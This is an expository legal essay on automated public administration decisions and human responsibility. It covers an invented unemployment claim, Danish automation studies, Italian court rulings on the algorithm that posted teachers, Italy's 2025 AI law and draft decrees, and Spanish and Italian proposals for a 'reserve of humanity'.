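# Automated administrative decisions and human responsibility

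## How administrative decisions are made and where machines enter

An administrative decision is a public authority's binding act that settles an individual case. For example, a tax office sets a bill, a ministry assigns a teacher to a school, or a consulate refuses a visa. Such decisions differ from regulations, which apply to everyone, and from court judgments. Some authorities were already using computer programs to calculate income tax in the 1970s. Sweden's National Audit Office estimated that 13 national agencies made 137 million automated decisions in 2019, 121 million of them with no official involved (Røhl, 2022, *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*).

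Administrative law developed on the assumption that an official reads the file, weighs it and signs the decision. When software does some or all of that work, lawyers have to ask whether a person can still be responsible for the outcome in more than name, and what fair procedure requires of an authority that uses a machine. Some argue for a "reserve of humanity", a doctrine under which machines may not make certain public decisions.

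### One claim, from application to appeal

In an invented case, a hospital cleaner named Maria loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. Under the statute, also invented, anyone with at least twelve months of insured work in the past two years is entitled to the benefit, parental leave counts as work, and the monthly sum is 60 per cent of the earlier wage. The benefits office may also pay a one-off hardship grant where the circumstances justify it. Maria has nine months of insured work and five months of parental leave, fourteen in total, so she qualifies for the benefit. She is behind with the rent and also asks for the grant.

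She applies through an online form. Software can check that she has filled in every field, sort the claim into the right queue and send her a receipt.

The office then has to establish the facts. A program fetches Maria's wages from the tax register and her address from the population register, and flags anything that does not match. Another program may score the claim for fraud risk, which can determine how closely an official examines the claim. In *An Introduction to Automated Decision Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation*, Hofmann (2021) found that authorities used automation most in these early stages, to pick out cases and investigate them, and warned that the results could shape the decision in advance. Systems that covered every stage were rare. His example was the speed camera that measures a car's speed and posts the fine to its owner. Maria's claim goes wrong at the fact-finding stage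 because her parental leave sits in a register that the program does not search. The program therefore finds only nine months of work and flags the claim as three months short.

Because the office now intends to refuse, it must tell Maria what it has found and let her answer. This is the hearing, which is often just an exchange of letters. Software can draft the office's letter, translate it and sort the replies by subject. Maria writes back in two lines that she was at home with a baby, but the online form may well have no box for that. *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook from the Council of Europe (the human rights organisation of European states, separate from the EU), says that authorities should then offer another channel, so that people can submit facts the algorithm cannot take in.

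The next step is assessment, or applying the statute to the facts. A program can calculate an award and recommend it to an official for approval, or it can issue the award itself. In *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) studied four areas of Danish administration in 2019 and 2020 (Roehl is the Røhl cited for the Swedish figures). In three of them, sickness benefit, farm subsidies and property valuation, software issued 70 to 80 per cent of decisions without an official. Where data were missing or a case needed judgment, the system suggested steps to a caseworker, who carried them out and returned the case to the system.

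Maria then receives the decision with the reasons for it, including the facts and the legal rule it rests on, and is told how she can contest it. Software can draft the reasons from stock paragraphs. When the Danish offices did this, the letters became formally more complete but not always easier to understand. Farmers received ten to fifteen pages of text and maps. The property tax system weighs more than 100 data points and compares each home with 15 others nearby, and the need to give reasons influenced the choice of model. A head of department told Roehl and Crompvoets that more aggressive machine learning would have given better valuations, but that staff could explain this version to owners.

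If the office refuses, Maria can ask it to look again and can then go to a tribunal or court. The official who refused her should take no part in the appeal. Software can also sort appeals and draft replies, but a reviewer who runs the same program on the same registers will find the same nine months, so the review helps Maria only if somebody checks evidence beyond those registers.

### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

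The decision on Maria's monthly benefit is bound, meaning that the law fixes the outcome once the office knows the facts. Two careful officials should arrive at the same sum. The decision on the hardship grant is discretionary. The office may choose between lawful outcomes by weighing interests, and the statute doesn't specify how many weeks of unpaid rent are enough.

A conventional program applies the same instruction every time. This suits a bound decision well but can be unlawful for a discretionary one. Roehl (2023) explains in *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration* that where the law obliges an authority to consider individual circumstances, the authority must not leave the decision to a system that cannot depart from its guidelines. Lawyers in common-law countries call doing so fettering discretion. An office whose program refuses every grant below a fixed threshold of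 four weeks of arrears has stopped making the choice that the legislature gave it. The Council of Europe advises authorities to "generally" avoid full automation where they have discretion, which leaves room for exceptions.

The line between the two kinds of decision is less clear than the labels suggest. If the statute also required that Maria had lost her job through no fault of her own, the outcome would still be bound, but somebody would have to judge what happened between her and her employer, because no register records it.

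How much of the work software does is separate from how much choice the law leaves. Roehl describes a scale of automation. At the bottom, the system gathers data and shows them to the official. Further up, it also suggests a decision, and at the top it decides alone. Only decisions at the top are fully automated, meaning that an authority issues them with no human judgment in the individual case. The rest are hybrid decisions, to which both a person and an algorithm contribute.

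Hybrid decisions are harder to classify than they look. Røhl borrows a scheme from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who divided decision-making into gathering information, developing options and choosing among them. An authority can automate any of these and leave the rest to people. If software has already selected the facts and worked out the options, an official who makes the final choice may still have little to choose from. Two officials using the same software may also treat its suggestion differently. One may take it as a hint while the other approves whatever appears, and the file will look the same in both cases. The tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking is usually called automation bias.

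### Written rules and learned rules

The software in Maria's case is rule-based, meaning that people read the statute and wrote its conditions into code. Machine learning instead works from past decisions. In Hofmann's example of visas, developers feed a system the characteristics of past applicants and officials' decisions on their applications, and the system calculates parameters that link the two. It then applies these parameters to a new applicant, without anyone needing to have written a rule such as "if this, then refuse".

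*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides the field more finely. It separates hand-coded systems from "glass-box" models, which learn from data but which experts can still inspect. One example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Even experts cannot follow the learned logic of "black-box" models and have to test them from outside. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, usually come from an outside company that controls the training. New York City used one in a chatbot for business owners, and it wrongly told them they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agentic systems, which carry out chains of steps on their own, are still at an early stage in government.

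The choice of technique affects how well an official can meet the duty to give reasons. With written rules, the official can in principle trace a refusal to the condition that Maria failed to meet. With a learned model, the official may be able to say only that her claim resembles others that officials refused in the past, which is not a legal ground for refusal.

Written rules can also produce wrong decisions. Rystrøm and colleagues point to benefit platforms in several American states that typically failed because rules were coded wrongly, not because of statistics. They also describe a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which looks neutral but may shut out women on maternity leave. Maria's nine months are a similar error, since anyone can read the code, yet its answer is wrong for her and every other parent in her position. Hofmann compares such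 software to administrative rule-making because programmers who translate a statute into code decide in advance how the office will treat a whole class of people, often without the procedure that a formal regulation would need.

### The duties of good administration

Good administration is the body of duties that an authority owes in a procedure. Roehl notes that no definitive list exists, although most democracies have similar rules, and that some scholars see them as a counterweight to the power an authority has over a single citizen. The main ones, drawn from the Council of Europe's principles, from a definition by the legal scholar Peter Cane that Roehl quotes, and from the duty of care in EU law, are these:

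- The authority acts within its legal powers and uses them only for the purpose for which it holds them.
- It treats like cases alike unless it has an objective reason for a difference.
- It considers what is relevant and nothing else, and no official decides a case in which he or she has a personal interest.
- It takes care to establish the facts before it decides.
- It restricts a person's rights no further than its aim requires.
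- It hears the person before it takes a decision that affects his or her rights or interests.
- It decides within a reasonable time.
- It gives reasons, in clear language, that state the facts and the law behind the decision.
- It tells the person how to challenge an unfavourable decision and by when.
- It protects personal data and lets people see what it holds about them.

The Council of Europe recommends that the reasons given for an automated decision cover both the logic of the algorithm and the decision in the particular case. It also recommends that people be able to ask for a human to make or review a decision that significantly affects their rights or interests. These recommendations do not bind states, but national statutes often impose the underlying duties. Denmark's General Administrative Law Act, for instance, imposes a duty to give reasons.

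Software can help an authority to meet these duties. A program is fast and treats like cases alike more reliably than a group of tired clerks. Hofmann argues that the EU duty of care obliges authorities to use relevant data of sufficient quality where they exist, and arguably to use software to analyse them. Software is more likely to do harm where someone has to listen or explain. An experienced Danish caseworker told her long-term unemployed clients beforehand what the automatic letters would mean, because the letters tended to be cold and rigid. She told Roehl and Crompvoets that she thought some colleagues did the same, but that they did not really discuss it with their manager.

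### Whose act it is, who explains it and who pays

"Responsibility" can mean at least three things here. One is attribution, the legal rule that determines whose act a decision is. A benefits office is a legal entity and cannot sign a decision itself, so the law treats what its officials do in their posts as the office's own act. The statute gives the power to the office, and the head of the office delegates the work to managers and caseworkers. When a caseworker signs Maria's refusal, the office has refused her. The refusal stands even if the caseworker later resigns, and Maria's appeal is against the office.

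Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that scholars disagree about whether this duty should fall on the official who relied on the system's output, the agency that deployed the system, or the company that built it. Liability is the duty to pay for the damage. The Council of Europe places it on the authority even where a private supplier provided the software. Some legal systems also allow claims against an official personally for a fault separable from the job.

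Under the Council of Europe's approach, attribution extends fairly easily to machines. Nobody can hold a machine to account, so the Council's handbook recommends treating an automated decision as if officials had made it, with full responsibility on the authority. Maria can then take the authority to court, and it has money to pay her, but this doesn't mean that anyone there has thought about her case.

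Suppose her two lines about the baby went into the file unread. A caseworker sees the refusal as one of eighty on the screen that afternoon and approves it within seconds. The office now has a signed decision, a court would know whom to summon, and public funds will cover the damage if the refusal was unlawful, yet no one has asked about the five missing months. The central problem of automated administration is that a signature can attribute a decision to someone even though nobody has exercised judgment. This is the reason for the demand for meaningful human involvement, in which a person really assesses the case and can change the outcome.

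The gap can also open higher in the hierarchy. The Danish managers whom Roehl and Crompvoets interviewed were only partly aware that they were formally responsible for automated decisions, and tended to assume that the IT unit was. The researchers found no official document that divided oversight between units. Managers had plenty of figures on caseloads but struggled to judge the quality of the decisions. One head of department, wondering how to oversee a system that decided most cases alone, asked, "Do you [actually] have to?" The study covered four policy areas in one country, so it cannot show how common such confusion is. But Denmark has more experience with digital government than most countries, and less experienced ones seem unlikely to do better.

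## Italy's teacher postings and the rule against purely algorithmic decisions

In Italy, schoolteachers brought to court the question of whether anyone had really decided their cases. Law 107 of 2015, the *Buona Scuola* ("good school") act, allowed the education ministry to hire teachers on permanent contracts in one extraordinary national round, and the ministry used software to match thousands of them with posts. Some who had taught for years were sent hundreds of kilometres from home, and nobody could tell them why. Most Italian law on automated decisions grew out of their lawsuits, because Parliament had legislated very little on the subject. Galetta and D'Ancona, in *Italy*, a survey of the national rules, find no statutory definition of an automated administrative decision. The general law on administrative procedure, Law 241 of 1990, only directs authorities to use automated tools.

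### How the software placed the teachers

The ministry hired in phases. Phase B filled the vacancies left over from ordinary recruitment. Phase C followed a few weeks later with additional posts, meant to extend what schools could offer and to cover short absences. Teachers submitted one application for both phases. Each teacher ranked all the provinces of Italy, and those qualified to support pupils with disabilities also ranked support posts against ordinary ones. The statute required the ministry to go through each teacher's provinces in order of preference and, within each province, through the kinds of post in the order the teacher preferred. This was close to a pure bound decision. Given enough time, someone with the ranking list and the vacancies could have worked out the postings on paper.

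The claimants in the leading case were upper secondary teachers who sued the ministry and its office for Bari, in Puglia. The ministry had picked them in phase B, in September 2015. They had asked for upper secondary schools but were assigned to lower secondary ones, in subjects they had never taught and in provinces far from their own. Weeks later, in phase C, colleagues with fewer points on the same list received permanent jobs in their chosen subject and home province.

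The teachers' higher scores had apparently put them at a disadvantage, which could happen without any error in the code. Suppose a teacher with 90 points comes up in phase B, when the only vacancies left are far to the north, and the program reaches a colleague with 60 points only in phase C, after the ministry has released new posts in Bari. The program follows its instructions in each phase, yet the teacher with the higher score gets the worse post. The teachers could not establish whether this was the cause or whether the program had ignored their preferences, because they did not know how it worked. They also complained that the decisions contained no reasons and that they could find no official who had looked at their individual situations.

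The Lazio Regional Administrative Court in Rome, a court of first instance, dismissed the teachers' claim in December 2016. They appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. In August 2017, with the appeal still pending, it ordered the ministry to look again, "beyond computer automatisms", and to offer the teachers local posts that suited their profile and rank. The regional school office corrected the postings a year later. Officials could evidently find suitable posts, but they looked for them only under a court order, nearly three years after the original postings.

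The national transfer round of 2016 led to a second wave of claims. Teachers hired in phase C complained that the program had moved them to distant provinces even though there were vacancies in the provinces they had ranked first.

### Two courts, two objections

In judgment 9230 of 2018, the Lazio court in Rome found for these later claimants on two grounds. The first, which had little to do with software, was that the ministry had made no exception to the rule keeping support teachers in their posts for five years, so they could not compete for ordinary posts. The second was that the ministry had carried out no administrative activity at all, because it had left the transfers to an unknown algorithm. In the court's view, computers may serve an administrative procedure but may not replace it.

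The Lazio court took the same position in judgments 6606 and 10964 of 2019. Cerioni (2026) notes that the second judgment again found no real administrative activity. In a passage quoted by Nicotra and Varone (2019), the judges asked whether the size and complexity of a procedure could justify handing it to a wholly impersonal mechanism that cannot assess individual cases, and the court decided that they could not. Galetta and D'Ancona summarise the court's view as being that even a preset algorithm can never provide the procedural protections of Law 241.

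This objection is too broad. It applies equally to a program that places every teacher correctly and one that scatters them across the country, and publishing the code would not resolve it. Taken literally, it would also cast doubt on the machine marking of answer sheets in recruitment exams, which the Council of State approved in October 2019 because it involves no evaluation and protects candidates' anonymity.

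By then the Council had already decided the first teachers' appeal. In judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019 it too ruled for the claimants, but from almost the opposite starting point. Some procedures are serial, with masses of applications, objectively provable facts and no discretion. For these, the judges thought, software that leads straight to the final decision deserves encouragement. It saves time and keeps out the careless or dishonest official. They came close to calling such automation a duty under Article 97 of the Constitution, which requires the administration to function well. (Galetta and D'Ancona present the hostile rulings as an early phase that the Council then corrected. The dates are untidier, since the Lazio court repeated its objection in May and again in September 2019, after the Council had rejected the premise.)

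The Council could accept automation because it held that the technical rule inside the program remains a general administrative rule, which people write and the machine only applies. Hofmann similarly compares coding with rule-making, but the Council attached legal consequences to this view. An algorithmic rule must satisfy the ordinary principles of publicity, reasonableness and proportionality. It must also contain a definite answer for every possible case, because a computer has no discretion to fill gaps. The authority must therefore exercise any discretion granted by the statute when it designs the tool.

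The rule must also be "knowable" (*conoscibile*) in every respect: who wrote it and how, how it produces decisions, which priorities it assigns and which data count as relevant. The authority has to translate the formula into the legal rule it expresses, so that citizens and judges can understand it. A court can then review the whole process, from building the program to entering the data, and assess whether the rule itself is logical. Galetta and D'Ancona report that in 2016 the Council had reviewed the formulas behind state funding of the performing arts only within limits, treating them as a matter of technical discretion.

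The teachers won because nobody could work out why the program had not given people so high on the list the postings they preferred. The Council held that this was enough to invalidate the procedure. The judges added that the results looked irrational and seemed to contradict the statute's rule on preferences.

The ministry lost under the Lazio approach because no official had taken part, and under judgment 2270 because it had kept the rule secret. A transparent program that followed the statute would have satisfied the Council with no person involved in the individual postings. This position is much more workable for a ministry with thousands of posts to fill, but it puts nearly all the human judgment at the drafting stage. The drafters must foresee every case, and when they fail, as with the parental leave in Maria's benefit claim, the first person to consider the case may be a judge. The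 Council accepted this, quoting with approval the view that courts may have to make the first human assessment of matters a machine has already assessed. People who cannot afford a lawsuit may never get that assessment.

### Three principles from data protection law

Eight months later, the same section of the Council heard the ministry's appeal against judgment 9230. The ministry argued that an algorithm simply expresses the ministry's directives in mathematical form. The Council rejected that argument in judgment 8472 of 13 December 2019, but did not share the Lazio court's hostility to algorithmic decisions.

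The court kept most of its April reasoning, but it no longer took the neutrality of software for granted. It observed that whoever chooses a model and then selects and orders the data makes value judgments, consciously or not. It also accepted automation in discretionary decisions, seeing no reason in principle to exclude them. It even doubted the old distinction between bound and discretionary decisions, since every exercise of public power involves finding some facts and checking the decision against the purpose of the statute. It thought automation could be particularly useful where the discretion is technical.

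Because many more decisions could now be automated, the safeguards mattered more. The Council drew them largely from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It settled on three principles in this judgment, its companions 8473 and 8474, and judgment 881 of 2020.

The Council kept the principle of knowability from its April ruling and found new support for it in the GDPR. Articles 13 and 14 oblige whoever processes personal data to tell people about automated decision-making and, where the process is fully automated, to give meaningful information about its logic. Article 15 lets the person demand this information, even after the decision. The Council also rejected trade secrecy as an objection, holding that a company that puts its software at the service of public power accepts the transparency that goes with it. Galetta and D'Ancona interpret the duty as covering both the source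 code and an explanation that ordinary citizens can follow, and they trace it to the much older duty to give reasons.

Under the rule of non-exclusivity, an automated result may not be the only basis of a decision, and a person must be able to check, confirm or reject it. The Council derived the rule from Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are made without human involvement and have legal or similar effects on them. The judges concluded that there must always be an identifiable centre of responsibility able to verify that the algorithm's result is lawful and logical.

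The Council based the principle of non-discrimination on recital 71 of the GDPR's preamble. Recitals explain a regulation but are not binding by themselves, so the court developed more of this principle itself. An authority must use suitable mathematical or statistical methods, correct inaccurate data, keep the risk of error low and prevent discriminatory effects on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinion or health. This adds a separate safeguard, because an official can know and understand a rule and approve its results without noticing whom it disadvantages.

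The principle of non-exclusivity, under which a decision may never come from software alone, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. A few paragraphs earlier, the Council had repeated that software leading directly to the final decision should be encouraged in serial procedures.

Under this wording, the authority must *be able* to carry out the necessary check, which is less than a duty to carry it out every time. On a lenient reading, it is enough that competent people are responsible for the program, test it and can step in when something looks wrong. Galetta and D'Ancona seem to favour this reading when they describe the duty as selection and verification in advance, with constant testing and updating. On a strict reading, somebody must examine each decision before it is issued.

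The lenient reading makes mass procedures possible, and it is probably the only one that makes the judgment consistent. It also brings non-exclusivity close to ordinary quality control. A caseworker who approves a screenful of refusals without reading them would meet the requirement, since nothing prevented her from reading them. Under the strict reading she would not, but that reading gives up most of the savings that led the Council to welcome automation.

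### From the courts to the Public Contracts Code

The three principles entered legislation in 2023 through Article 30 of the new Public Contracts Code (Legislative Decree 36/2023), which governs how authorities buy goods, works and services. The article encourages authorities to automate their purchasing where possible and allows them to use artificial intelligence, subject to conditions. Bidders have a right to know about automated decision-making that affects them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The process must include a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting the automated decision". The authority must take technical and organisational measures against discrimination and publish a list of the systems it uses.

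The phrase "capable of" preserves the ambiguity of 2019. Galetta and D'Ancona offer a way to make it more concrete, suggesting that the authority may need an internal algorithm manager, a natural person who can explain the system to competing bidders. Being able to explain a result lets an official reasonably confirm or reject it, and it is hard to see how an official could do either without that ability. This test is more demanding than access to an override button, and a court could apply it by asking the official for an explanation.

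Article 30 also put the principles in writing for economic operators, many of them companies, whereas the GDPR covers natural persons. A construction firm bidding for a road contract therefore had a statutory guarantee against purely algorithmic decisions two years before Parliament legislated for public administration in general. Galetta and D'Ancona note that scholars would apply the contents of Article 30 to all automated administration, but the text covers only public contracts.

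Even there, a bidder may struggle to rely on Article 30. Cerioni describes judgment 758/2026 of the Marche regional court, in which a company challenged an exclusion decision. The company argued that the report behind the decision was so illogical and generic that it raised a well-founded suspicion of undeclared and poorly checked AI use, in breach of Article 30. The authority won. According to Cerioni's summary, the activity at issue was at most mere research, and nobody had proved that AI was involved. Such proof is hard to obtain because only the authority knows which tools its staff used, and a badly written report is weak evidence of AI, since officials also write illogical reports without it.

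### When the system only advises

The Council of State had drawn a similar line in judgment 4857 of 2025, which held that the three principles do not apply to a mere support tool. Some such line is necessary, because officials use search engines, spreadsheets and spelling checkers, and nobody wants a benefits office to have to disclose their source code. But if the line depends on what an authority calls its system, the authority can avoid the principles by describing a decision as advice.

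If the education ministry had run the same program in 2015 and then asked a clerk to approve ten thousand proposed postings, the teachers would have landed in the same provinces for the same unknown reasons. But the ministry could have argued that the principles did not apply because a person had decided, with the software only as support. The teachers would also have had more trouble finding out what went wrong, because the clerk's signature would have obscured the rule that produced the result.

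In its earlier judgment 8472, the Council described the algorithm that moved the teachers as an organisational device and a tool for procedure and investigation. It still required, as minimum guarantees for *every* use of algorithms in public decision-making, that the algorithm be knowable and the decision attributable to the authority. On that reasoning, a system cannot fall outside the principles merely because it is a tool. Galetta and D'Ancona draw a better boundary with their broad notion of an algorithmic decision, which includes systems that do not act alone but are decisive in the final human decision.

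A court applying this test would ask whether the official could see the grounds for the output, whether she had other evidence and time to read it, and whether anyone in the office had ever departed from the recommendation, and with what result. The principles would not normally apply to a program that retrieves earlier judgments for a lawyer, but they would apply to one that ranks applicants if the office adopts the ranking unchanged, however the program's manual describes it. Judgment 4857 does little damage to the principles if courts read "mere" in this way. If courts check only for a signature, the exception covers most of the hybrid decisions for which the principles matter.

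Data protection law already closes part of the gap. The Italian data protection authority penalised the social security agency INPS for using data-mining software to give workers' medical certificates a credibility score. Such a score directs suspicion, even though it does not itself refuse anyone anything. The same authority required qualified staff to assess the overall position of each taxpayer selected by software as a possible evader before calling the person in. Both systems could be described as support tools, but the safeguards still applied.

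Access to documents may be another route. In judgment 4929 of 2025, the Council of State held that technical difficulty does not justify refusing a request for access. It had rejected a similar excuse, trade secrecy, in 2019. Bruno, in the journal *Questione Giustizia*, notes that administrative courts have protected people partly by allowing access to source code, and have examined probabilistic and machine-learning systems as well as deterministic ones. The general right of access in Law 241 predates the three principles and arguably does not depend on them, so a person might use it to learn what a supposed support tool did, though only if she knew the tool existed.

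In judgment 1895 of 2026, which Cerioni quotes, the Lazio court restated its old concern in less absolute terms, holding that automated procedures may not leave out the reserve of humanity. It gave this reserve a constitutional basis and used the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, as an interpretive guide. Seven years earlier, the Council of State had drawn on the Constitution to justify taking people out of routine work. The two positions are compatible if the reserve requires only that somebody remain answerable and able to intervene, but not if it requires a person in every case. The word "able" left the same question open in 2019. Rossa's *Note sul principio di non esclusività algoritmica* starts from non-exclusivity and treats the reserve as the guiding criterion for public use of AI.

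### One person, solely responsible

Parliament first addressed public administration as a whole in Law 132, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, which dates from 23 September 2025. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025), says the law took effect on 10 October 2025 and calls it the first comprehensive national AI statute in the EU. Under Article 14(2), authorities may use AI as a tool to support administrative decision-making. A human being must stay free to decide and "remains solely responsible" for every decision or procedure that involved AI.

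This wording makes the support-tool exception untenable for AI. If every lawful use of AI is support, and support is exempt from the three principles, then the principles apply to no lawful use of AI. Article 14(1) also weighs against the exception, because it requires authorities to ensure that people can know how the AI works and trace its use, with no exemption for systems that only advise.

Article 14(2) may bar full automation even of bound decisions, since its text does not distinguish them from discretionary ones. A system that issues a decision by itself is hard to describe as supporting anybody, and a person who never sees the case has exercised no decision-making power in it. Galetta and D'Ancona read the paragraph as codifying the principle of non-exclusivity. On its natural reading, it goes further than the lenient version of that principle.

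There are two reasonable arguments against this. The first compares Article 14 with neighbouring articles. Under Article 15, every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence "is always reserved" to the judge, and Article 7 always leaves the clinical decision to the medical profession. Article 14 has no such phrase. The drafters could have reserved decisions to officials in the same way, but they wrote a rule about responsibility instead. The second argument relies on Article 3(5), under which the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. An authority could argue that a general ban on automated bound decisions would be such an obligation.

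Neither argument quite succeeds. Article 14 allocates responsibility, but it also limits AI to a supporting role, and that limit would be pointless if the system could decide alone. As for Article 3(5), one can read Article 14(2) as a rule about how an authority exercises its own powers, added to a principle that Italian courts had applied for years. The better view, though not a certain one, is that an AI system may not issue even a bound decision without a person. Article 14(2) does not specify how much that person must do, so spending ten seconds on a case and clicking to approve it may satisfy the wording.

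The prohibition matters less than it seems because of how the law defines AI. Article 2 adopts the AI Act's definition, which covers systems that *infer* from their input how to generate an output. The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules people have written. Most conventional benefit and tax calculators would therefore fall outside Article 14. If the program that posted the teachers applied predetermined rules, as the Council of State believed, it would very probably fall outside too, even though the statute followed a decade of litigation over teacher postings.

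The courts' rulings still govern rule-based programs. An authority may fully automate serial decisions that involve no discretion if the rule is knowable, people can check and correct the results, and nobody suffers discrimination. Italian legislation, for example, lets municipal one-stop shops automatically issue receipts for certain business declarations that pass a completeness check. The Highway Code also permits automatic detection of several offences, though the Court of Cassation required in 2023 that the device be technically approved. Separating rule-based from learning programs makes some sense, because written rules are easier to inspect in advance than learned ones. But it makes protection depend on the technique, while the person affected cares about the result, and readable rules can also fail badly, as Maria's missing parental leave shows.

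The phrase "solely responsible" raises a different difficulty. It can be read simply as meaning that an authority cannot blame the computer for a decision. Yet the paragraph refers to "the person", where one might expect the authority, and does not specify whether the responsibility is disciplinary, financial or merely formal. An official may bear it for the output of a model that she did not choose and cannot inspect. Article 14(3) requires measures, including training, to ensure responsible use, but Article 14(4) requires authorities to manage with their existing staff and money. If an office lacks the hours to check cases properly, it is likely to have a responsible person only on paper.

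### The draft decrees of 2026

Law 132 gave the government twelve months to settle some of the details in implementing decrees. On 10 June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two drafts, which went to Parliament as Acts 418 and 421. Ferrari (2026), a technology lawyer, stressed at the time that neither text was final. Act 418 deals with policing, criminal offences and court claims for damage that AI causes. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, promised when he presented it that AI would never replace human decisions, according to Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA. Piantedosi* (2026).

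Act 421, which the Senate published as *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), is the draft decree that concerns public administration. It reached the Senate on 3 July without several of the required opinions. The data protection authority, Garante Privacy (2026), issued one of the missing opinions on 29 July, the latest step that can be documented. The twelve months ran out on 10 October 2026, subject to any extension, and it remains uncertain whether the government adopted either decree in time.

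Adoption would settle few of the questions about Article 14 anyway. Article 39 of Act 421, on public administration, puts the minister for public administration in charge of policy on recruiting and training public employees, with help from the National School of Administration and the universities. According to the government's explanatory report, it does essentially nothing else. It does not define what the responsible person must check, and it does not change the legal position of bound decisions or rule-based software.

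The next article, Article 40, is far more exact, but it protects workers. An employer may not hire, discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the basis of automated processing. A natural person with the necessary powers must make the final decision, and can re-examine the premises of the algorithm's assessment and depart from it, giving reasons. The worker can ask for an intelligible explanation of the system's part in the decision and the main parameters it used. A dismissal that breaches the ban is void. The explanatory report presents these rules as guarantees in relations between private parties. If a public authority used AI to help decide to refuse a citizen a benefit, the citizen would have no equally precise provision to rely on.

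## The proposal to reserve some decisions for humans

Italian law leaves open whether a person must judge each case or only be able to step in. The reserve of humanity would settle this in advance for a class of decisions by barring authorities from handing them to a machine at all, however good the machine is and however closely people watch it. The Lazio court used the phrase in 2026, but it comes from Spain. Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, recalls hearing it from a colleague, Silvia Diez, at a seminar. He brought it into the Spanish debate on AI in 2019. Giovanni Gallone, a judge at Italy's Council of State, used it in the title of a 2023 book.

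Ponce Solé and Gallone use the phrase for different rules. Ponce Solé would reserve discretionary decisions for humans, mainly because he thinks machines cannot make them properly. Gallone objects to fully automating any administrative decision because of how this affects the person subject to it.

### Ponce Solé's argument from due care

Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, grants that machines process more information than people do, don't tire, and may decide similar cases more consistently. He starts from the duty of care, which requires an official to give each relevant factor its due weight. He therefore sees discretion as room that the law gives an official to look for the best decision in the public interest in a particular case. Spanish lawyers have traditionally described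 it as a free choice between options to which the law is indifferent.

A rule-based program cannot exercise discretion and therefore fetters it. Spanish lawyers have no name for fettering, but Ponce Solé found a ruling that fits the doctrine. In October 2015, Spain's Supreme Court struck down part of a decree on medicine prices because it made the price review an automatic calculation based on a single parameter, although the statute had given the authority discretion.

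Learned systems partly escape this objection, since nobody has written out their answers beforehand. Ponce Solé argues that they still lack two things. One is empathy, which he defines as the ability to understand other people, including their difficulties and weaknesses, and to adapt one's behaviour. He distinguishes it from sympathy, so an official can be empathetic and still impartial. A claimant's poverty, disability or honest mistake is a relevant factor, and a decision-maker who cannot grasp it will leave it out. He writes that machines can imitate empathy but cannot put themselves in anyone's place, because they do not fall ill, grow old or die.

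The other is abductive inference, which means reasoning from puzzling evidence to the best explanation for it. Ponce Solé opens his article with an example. In September 1983, computers at a Soviet command centre reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, correctly concluded that it was a false alarm. A rule such as "if the system reports a launch, pass on the warning" would have led to the wrong decision, because Petrov had to consider what else could explain the signal. Ponce Solé classes rule-based AI as deductive and statistical AI as inductive, and concludes that neither can reason as Petrov did.

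A machine that lacks both abilities will miss relevant factors, so an authority that lets it exercise discretion alone breaches the duty of care. Ponce Solé adds two procedural arguments. Spanish law requires authorities to hear a person before deciding against them, and he takes this to mean that a human must consider what the person says. That would rule out a fully automated refusal even for a bound decision such as the one on Maria's unemployment benefit. He also argues that a model whose workings nobody can follow cannot provide the reasons of fact and law that a discretionary decision needs.

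His conclusion is more cautious than his premises. He argues that, as a precaution, authorities should not fully automate discretionary decisions with current technology unless a statute expressly allows it and explains why good administration would not suffer. He would always allow them to use AI to support a human decision.

The inference from missing empathy to a breach of duty is weak, because the duty of care governs what an official does, not what the official feels. By Ponce Solé's own figure, about one person in a hundred is a psychopath without empathy. Some of them presumably work in public offices, and it would be odd to call their decisions unlawful for that reason alone. The duty requires giving proper weight to somebody's illness or rent arrears. Ponce Solé could answer that a decision-maker who has never felt anything will get the weight wrong in unusual cases. That is plausible,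 but it is a claim about performance, which an authority could test.

### What Spanish law has taken up

Spanish law already reserves certain public powers for career civil servants, because their protected status helps them resist political and private pressure. Ponce Solé uses this rule as his model. If the law may restrict a task to one kind of official because of what qualifies them for it, it may also restrict a task to human beings.

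Catalonia adopted a rule of this type before the debate had a name. Article 44.2 of its Law 26/2010 allows automated action only for acts that a program can produce from objective criteria and parameters. This wording would still allow automation that fetters an office's discretion, since a fixed threshold of rent arrears for Maria's hardship grant would count as an objective parameter.

The Charter of Digital Rights, which the Spanish government approved in 2021, comes closer to the full proposal. It reserves discretionary decisions for people, unless legal rules provide for automating them with adequate safeguards. But the charter is not binding, and its wording might allow a regulation alone to create the exception. Ponce Solé, whose slogan is "No Automation Without Representation", argues that the Spanish Constitution requires a statute, since Article 18.4 leaves it to the law to limit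 the use of computers.

The national statute on the public sector, Law 40/2015, defines automated administrative action but does not include the limit he wants, which he proposes adding to Article 41. When he last updated his survey, in March 2024, the idea appeared in only one regional statute and one non-binding charter.

### Gallone's argument from dignity

Gallone's book, *Riserva di umanità e funzioni amministrative*, starts from the person the decision affects. In the central passage, which Scarselli (2023) quotes in *Note in tema di intelligenza artificiale e di digitalizzazione delle attività umane*, Gallone argues that machines cannot judge morally because they lack consciousness. He describes consciousness as awareness of one's own existence, of other people's, and of the consequences of one's actions. He infers that a moral being must not be subject to the decisions of something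 that cannot judge morally.

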